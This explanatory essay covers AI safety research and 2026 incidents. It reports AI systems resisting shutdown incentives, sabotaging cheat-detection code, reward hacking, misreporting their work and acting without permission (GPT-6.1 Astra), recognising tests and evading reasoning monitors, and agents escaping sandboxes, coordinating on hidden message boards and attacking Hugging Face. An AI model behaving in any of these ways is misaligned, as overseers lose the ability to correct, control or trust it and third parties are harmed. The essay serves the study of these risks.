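Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. They trained a copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, this copy gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. As a control, they trained another copy on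 the same insecure code, but with requests that said it was for a class on computer security. That copy gave no such answers. The first copy seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that would secretly sabotage its user's code, and to have applied it to unrelated questions.

Other teams soon reproduced the effect. Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were harmful, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced much of it to internal features that correspond to a "toxic persona", and found that further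 training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This is encouraging for any project that tests its models after each step, provided the tests detect the fault.

Faults may also pass from one model to the next through data that looks innocent. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that did not fit the required format and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards, although the data contained nothing about animals.

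They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers. Transmission generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers also proved that if the two start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. A project that builds each new model from a close relative of the last therefore cannot rely on inspecting the training data.

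These experiments bear on one assumption of the Gandhi argument, that whoever makes a change can predict how it will affect the goals. Experienced researchers did not foresee that training a model on insecure code would make it hostile to humans, and an AI in charge of its own training might not have foreseen it either. The experiments do not test the argument itself, because people chose the training and the models could not refuse it.

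A model with altered goals can also interfere with work meant to expose them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model in programming environments where it could get a high score by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly did not become misaligned in other ways.

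Models are doing a growing share of the work on their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervise the work, and Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so the figure is not an independent measurement. An Anthropic study from August 2026 examined automated researchers that repair alignment failures. If such repairs are reliable, they could lower the failure rate at every step. But a model may be worst at finding the faults it shares with its successor, so somebody has to check the repairs by a method that does not depend on the same model's judgement.

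## Correcting, limiting and stopping the project's own AI

A project can rarely be certain that its AI has the right goals, so it also needs protection that works when the goals are wrong. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can stop the program and change it, but this becomes difficult when the system can foresee the interruption and act to prevent it.

### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction, retraining and shutdown without resisting. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum conditions for it:

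- The AI tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it and shut it down, even when it modifies itself, and it creates other AIs only if they are corrigible too.

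They thought that a failure to produce corrigible agents was reason enough to give up on a whole project or method.

A goal-directed system has a reason to violate these conditions, because it can usually achieve more of its present goal if it keeps that goal and keeps running. This is true even if the AI understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. It may then have a reason to act as though it had the intended goal until it is too powerful for anyone to correct, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

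Soares and colleagues objected to the remedy of subtracting points from the AI's score whenever it deceives people or blocks the button. They argued that the AI would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways of doing so that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. In their view, running such a search is a mistake even if the programmers expect it to fail. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster design that would burn the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

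### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues then studied a small version of the problem. An AI acts, its programmers choose whether to press a shutdown button, and the AI acts again. The programmers score its normal work by one rule and its behaviour after a press by another, which rewards shutting down. The AI should shut down when they press the button, but have no reason to prevent or cause a press. It should build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise do its normal work.

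The difficulty is choosing how much the shutdown is worth to the AI. Suppose, for example, that normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with a probability of 50 per cent. The AI can lower this probability to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 9. The table gives its expected score.

| Value of shutting down after a press | Leave the programmers alone | Work to prevent a press | Work to provoke a press |
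|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the AI places too little value on shutting down, it does best by preventing anyone from pressing its shutdown button, and if it places too much, it does best by getting the button pressed, perhaps by doing harm until the programmers react. Soares and colleagues proved that both failures occur whenever the AI can influence the press at some loss of utility and the designers set the value of shutting down low or high enough. The AI has a reason to interfere unless being shut down and continuing to run are worth the same to it.

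This solution, called utility indifference, has gaps. An AI that does not care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to repair it or to make sure the people in charge of the button have correct information. The designers also have to define a safe shutdown, which is hard for a system running a chemical plant, for example. Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all their requirements.

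In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) proposed AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would have no reason to pursue some of the dangerous intermediate aims that other goals encourage, such as surviving indefinitely. It could also act as a trip wire, because an AI that became capable of shutting itself down would do so and reveal the capability. They argue that designers can overcome the risk in the bottom row of the table, that the AI will manipulate people into pressing the button. Even if they are right, the AI does useful work only while that work is its best route to shutdown, so somebody has to control the other routes.

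### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a positive reason for an AI to leave its off switch alone. The paper models an AI that tries to maximise what is good for a human but is unsure how good a particular action would be. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

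Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with a probability of 0.8 and −20 with a probability of 0.2. If the AI acts at once, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If it waits, a perfectly informed human permits the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad. A veto is worth 0, so the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The AI gains 4 by waiting, which is the expected harm that the veto prevents. It gains this only if it treats the human's decision as information about the action. If it treats being switched off as a random event, waiting is never better than both alternatives.

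The gain shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the human decides wrongly, in either direction. Let *G* be the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good, here 8, and *L* the expected harm from the cases where it is bad, here 4. Waiting is then worth (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*, compared with *G* − *L* for acting at once, and the difference is

*L* − *e*(*G* + *L*).

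In the example, the AI gains 4 − 12*e* by waiting for the human. This gain is 2.8 if the human errs one time in ten and zero if the human errs one time in three. If the human errs more often than that, the AI does better by ignoring the human. The gain also shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. The next table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and changes only the AI's confidence.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
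|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a similar result for an AI whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

The first term is what the AI gains from an informed human. It grows with the AI's uncertainty and with π′, which measures how much more readily the human permits an action as its true value rises. The second term is what the AI would lose if someone pressed the switch at random. It grows with the size of the value the AI expects and with Pr(C), the chance that the human overrules its best guess. Sometimes the AI should not wait. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool has a clear task, and offering the toddler an off switch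 would be irresponsible.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because it could not then choose well between its options. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

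*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises two assumptions of the original analysis as typically unrealistic, the bell-curve belief and the particular pattern of human error. Its solution works for any belief and any pattern of error, and the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. But it keeps the rule that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out as a limitation. If the AI could learn what people want in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

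Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. An AI whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but which is uncertain what satisfies them, has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Because it isn't uncertain about whether satisfaction is the right goal, it doesn't treat their protests as evidence that the goal is mistaken.

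The protection the game offers also weakens as the AI becomes more capable, which is when a project needs it most. A more capable AI will usually be more confident in its judgements, and more often right that its judgement is better than people's, so it has less to gain by waiting for them to decide. A project therefore has good reason to want an off switch that works without the AI's agreement.

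### Limits by design

Other measures reduce what an AI can do, or what it has reason to do, so that a wrong goal causes less damage.

One way to limit an AI is to give it a bounded task. An AI that has to make a hundred paper clips has much less use for the world's iron than one that has to make as many as possible. The designers also have to limit its effort. If they score the AI by the probability that it has made exactly a hundred, it can always raise that probability slightly by counting them again with better equipment. They might let it stop when it is 99 per cent sure, or give it an hour and a fixed budget. The drawback is that people have to divide a large project into small tasks, specify each one and check the results, and the AI cannot pursue a good opportunity that nobody foresaw.

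Another is to penalise side effects. The designers subtract from the value of a plan some multiple λ of the changes it makes to the rest of the world:

score = value − λ × side effects.

Suppose an AI has to bring water to a farm. Pumping it from a river has a value of 10 and side effects of 2. Diverting the river has a value of 14 and side effects of 20. With no penalty for side effects, the AI diverts the river. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, the scores are 9 and 4, so it uses the pump. With λ = 6, even the pump scores −2, so the AI does nothing. A penalty strong enough to rule out every disaster may therefore rule out most useful work. Designers must also decide what counts as a side effect. If they count every difference from a world without the AI, curing a patient has a large side effect, because the patient goes on living. If they exempt the changes that people want, they have to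 specify what people want, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

A third measure is to restrict what the AI can access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes (restricted computing environments) and isolates them further with virtual machines and barriers around the whole network. OpenAI made these changes after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and it concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

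Restrictions block only the methods that designers have thought of. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Restrictions can also interrupt legitimate work. While preparing to release its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive cybersecurity, long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

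OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed limiting capability itself, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December. They would limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, and the limit could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. They argue that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding. The limit would mean forgoing any benefits that more capable systems could bring. Capability is also hard to measure. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure based on how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

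### Thresholds, safety cases and the authority to stop

Somebody in the project has to decide whether the restrictions are sufficient. Many developers now set out in advance how they will decide this in a safety framework, which is a published policy that ties levels of AI capability to required safeguards. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies.

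OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up unprecedented new routes, and the company must have safeguards during development too. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at this level.

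The distinction between deployment and development matters for internal safety because a dangerous AI can do harm before release. But a threshold does not prove that the safeguards work. To show that they do, a developer can use a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an organised, evidence-based argument that a particular deployment of a system is safe enough. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

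A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not cause severe harm", and divides it into parts that people can check. The parts might be that the model cannot reach outside systems, that monitors will notice in time if it does, and that staff can then stop it. Each part needs its own evidence, and the argument has to state its assumptions. This makes disagreements easier to locate, since a critic can accept the evidence about monitoring and dispute the evidence about containment. But a well-organised argument can still omit a danger nobody has thought of.

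In September 2026 OpenAI extended the idea from release to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

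The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main proposals in OpenAI's guidelines. Developers should review training data to avoid rewarding cheating, test the containment of models repeatedly, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also monitor runs live, with an alert that calls a person and automatically pauses the run. The guidelines do not cover the use of models inside or outside the company.

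For those uses OpenAI relies on staged release. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside customers. During research the company depends mostly on containment and monitoring, because that is when it knows least about the model's behaviour. As the model is given wider access, more depends on its own restraint. OpenAI initially planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Staging limits how many people a fault can affect, but it also delays the benefits, including for those who defend computer systems.

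A review protects people only if the reviewers can stop the work. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, but The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the group only makes recommendations and management makes the final decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Managers who are responsible for revenue as well as safety can overrule the group unless the board intervenes.

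The people in charge also need a technical way to stop the work quickly. OpenAI announced one called Control Room in November 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, it can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built it into the computing infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project to provide its own. Unlike the switch in the off-switch game, it is closer to one that doesn't rely on the AI's willingness to wait. It works only if the models cannot interfere with that infrastructure and somebody gives the command.

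OpenAI has published some evidence on how quickly its monitoring detects a problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which the company replayed the July attack with its newer monitors. The monitors issued an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The replay was a favourable test because the engineers who improved the monitors already knew about the attack. In a new incident in September, the monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

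### Pauses and a shelved model in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened and tested its research systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the pause followed the July attack and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had previously committed to slowing work on its own model for such reasons. OpenAI continued with smaller runs under stricter controls but kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

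On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a similar pause. By the end of the month, however, Anthropic had announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident.

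OpenAI's second pause began after 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited, unauthorised internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of the research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, and that OpenAI repaired them and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside organisations had reported further weaknesses and had not verified the company's repairs.

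In a separate case from the paused models, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Altman called the decision a normal part of business, since users would not have liked the model. The company hoped to train the same base model further. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

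These cases show that a leading developer can stop work on its most valuable models and bear some commercial cost. The September pause also exposed flaws that the August repairs had missed or never covered. But both pauses were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough to resume. GPT-6.1 was also easier to shelve than a model that worked well would have been, because its faults made it less useful to customers. A stronger test would be whether a developer stops a model that customers badly want and only the safety reviewers distrust.

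### What evaluations can establish

All these decisions rely on evaluations, and an evaluation may mislead if the model recognises it as a test. A model with bad goals has a reason to behave well while people are deciding whether to release or retrain it. A model that is not trying to deceive anyone may also have learned to behave more carefully in tests.

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model suspects it is being tested, so OpenAI could act on GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty in internal tests. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In September OpenAI described a test that used bait to measure how often models tried to compromise surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56 per cent of trials without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may have been better behaved, better at recognising bait, or both.

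If a model behaves well in 100 independent tests, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in less than about 3 per cent of such situations. But if it recognises 90 of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other ten show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and the limit rises to about 26 per cent. If it recognises all 100, the testers can't set a limit. They usually don't know how many tests the model recognised, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

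In a safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Similar scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour if the newer model recognises more of the tests.

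Capability tests have the same asymmetry. A model that writes a working attack in a test has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that applies its safeguards only when a model passes a threshold test could therefore apply them too late, and it is safer to assume a dangerous ability when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI did this in August, when it moved Astra work to its strictest security because the model might have reached the Critical level, weeks before it confirmed that the model had.

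Developers can make tests more realistic, look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. OpenAI's September guidelines propose thresholds for how often a model may recognise tests before the developer has to stop. Developers should not try to stay under such a threshold by training away the visible signs, since the model might still recognise tests without showing it.

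## How other people's AIs become a threat

A project that can correct, limit and stop its own AI still shares the world with projects that may not. If 20 independent projects each have a 95 per cent chance of being safe, as in the earlier example of ten, the chance that all 20 are safe is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

Even when projects average a 95 per cent chance of being safe, one reckless project can make it much less likely that they are all safe. If 19 projects each have a 99 per cent chance of being safe and one has a 20 per cent chance, the average is still about 95 per cent, but the chance that all 20 are safe is only about 17 per cent. If one of the careful projects then makes its AI perfectly safe, that chance rises by less than a fifth of a percentage point. If the reckless project instead reaches 95 per cent, the chance that all 20 are safe rises to about 78 per cent. A careful project may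 therefore do more good by helping its least safe rival than by perfecting its own AI.

### When failures are linked

Links between real projects can raise or lower the chance that all of them are safe. If all 20 use the same safety method, and it works either for everyone or for nobody, that chance is 95 per cent. If about half of each project's risk comes from a flaw they all share and the rest from its own mistakes, the chance is about 58 per cent.

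These figures make shared methods look better than they are. In each case, one AI in 20 is unsafe on average. When failures are independent, there are usually one or two unsafe AIs among many safe ones, and the owners of the safe AIs may be able to contain the damage. When all the projects share the flaw, all 20 AIs fail, so there are no safe AIs to help contain it.

Links between projects can also reduce the chance that all 20 are safe to zero. If exactly one project will take a profitable but dangerous shortcut, and nobody knows which, each project still has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, but one is certain to be unsafe. Something similar happens when careful companies turn down dangerous work and leave it to a less careful competitor. Competition can also lower each project's chance of being safe. If pressure to keep up reduces it to 90 per cent, and failures are otherwise independent,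 the chance that all 20 are safe falls to 12 per cent.

There is some evidence that one contractor's mistake could affect three competing AI companies at once. The contractor Irregular builds simulated networks where AI models can act as hackers without hurting anybody. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that some of these networks were connected to the real internet in the summer of 2026, and that the models under test included ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

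### Four sources of danger

What outsiders can do about an unsafe AI depends on how it became dangerous. A careless rival wants a safe AI but fails to build one, so it may accept help. Outsiders can publish safety methods, share reports of accidents, propose a merger or ask for inspections. Their main difficulty is finding out what the rival is doing, because it may never have released or announced its most dangerous model.

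A deliberate attacker may have an AI that works exactly as intended. Better control methods don't help against such an attacker, and could even make the AI a more reliable weapon. In October 2026 CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, said it had found attackers using freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reports that attacks that once took days now took a few hours, and that the attackers returned within days to victims who had not fully cleaned up. Outsiders can secure their own systems and prosecute the attackers, and the company that runs a model can close an attacker's account.

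Closing an account doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the model. Someone may steal it, or its developer may publish its trained parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter. The new holder can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't switch it off. The experiments on emergent misalignment needed only a few thousand examples, which suggests that such changes can take little effort. Outsiders therefore have to act early, by pressing developers to protect their models from theft and to test how dangerous a model is without its safeguards before publishing it. Nobody can recall every copy after publication, though outsiders can still prosecute misuse and defend themselves.

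An agent that leaves its maker's control can do harm that nobody intended. In October 2026 a security researcher was testing ARTEX, an AI tool that looks for security flaws, when, by the researcher's account, it escaped from its test environment. It then took customer data from WorkOS, an American technology company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, after the bulk download had finished. The researcher later came forward and claimed to have deleted the data. WorkOS and an independent firm used technical evidence to confirm whose tool it was, but the claim that the escape was an accident rests mainly on the researcher's word.

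A victim may not be able to tell these sources apart. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) mentions earlier reports that a China-linked group and a hacker who targeted South Korean banks had used ARTEX deliberately. Whatever the cause, a victim can shut the agent out and look for its maker, who may be able to stop it. If the agent had copied itself to other computers, even its maker might not be able to stop it.

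### A race that rewards carelessness

Carelessness can be a rational response to competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, since the winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

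A team's payoff is:

- 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds;
- 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI succeeds;
- 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster.

The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by taking fewer precautions.

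Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same *s*, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Now one team lowers its safety by 0.01:

1. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, which is 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains 0.01 × *s*.
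2. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

At *s* = 0.8 the team gains 0.008 and loses 0.005, so it takes the extra risk, and so does its rival. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would get if both took full precautions, but neither can improve its position by becoming more careful alone. For any number of teams, the same reasoning gives

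*s* = µ/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In the example with two teams, this is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster if it wins.

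If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its margin Δ over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to reduce its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

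*s* = Δ/*e*.

With full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

The table shows the chance of disaster in a race in which capability matters more (µ = 2), calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
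|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when capability matters little and enmity is low. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are never more dangerous than teams with either kind of knowledge.

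Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries, merge or agree on common aims. They also favour research directions in which taking risks brings little advantage. In 2013 they thought the real situation was close to total ignorance, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test results for many new models. This probably brings the race closer to the more dangerous columns of the table, although rivals still know little about unreleased models.

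These results depend heavily on there being a single winner. In the calculation with 20 projects, each project is a separate chance of disaster, whereas in the race model only the winner can cause a disaster, and the other teams do harm by making it hurry. If several teams go on to build powerful AIs, both dangers apply, and the race model understates the total risk.

The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but some make an AI more useful, which gives a team a commercial reason to keep them, as OpenAI had when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It treats every team as knowing exactly how much risk it is taking, whereas the overconfident leader who worried Hanson would take more than the equilibrium predicts. It leaves out binding agreements between teams and government supervision. Its payoffs cover only the teams, yet the two teams in the first example accept an even chance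 of disaster on behalf of everyone else in the world, who would gain nothing from one team finishing first instead of the other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another.

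Some of the tasks may have been impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the danger earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team had seen part of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff linked it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of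 the store. It repaired the system and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

The agents set up a new message board on 8 July. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted about 1,200 agents that used the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Rules about releasing models would therefore have done little to protect Hugging Face.

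Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In a later analysis, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The company found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests.

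Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its security system, which uses language models to sort through alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model they used. The company had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

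OpenAI learned of its role by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert led it to investigate agents that were now attacking its own research systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found among the agents' files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests, told the public on 21 July, and had shut down all training and use of the main model by 25 July.

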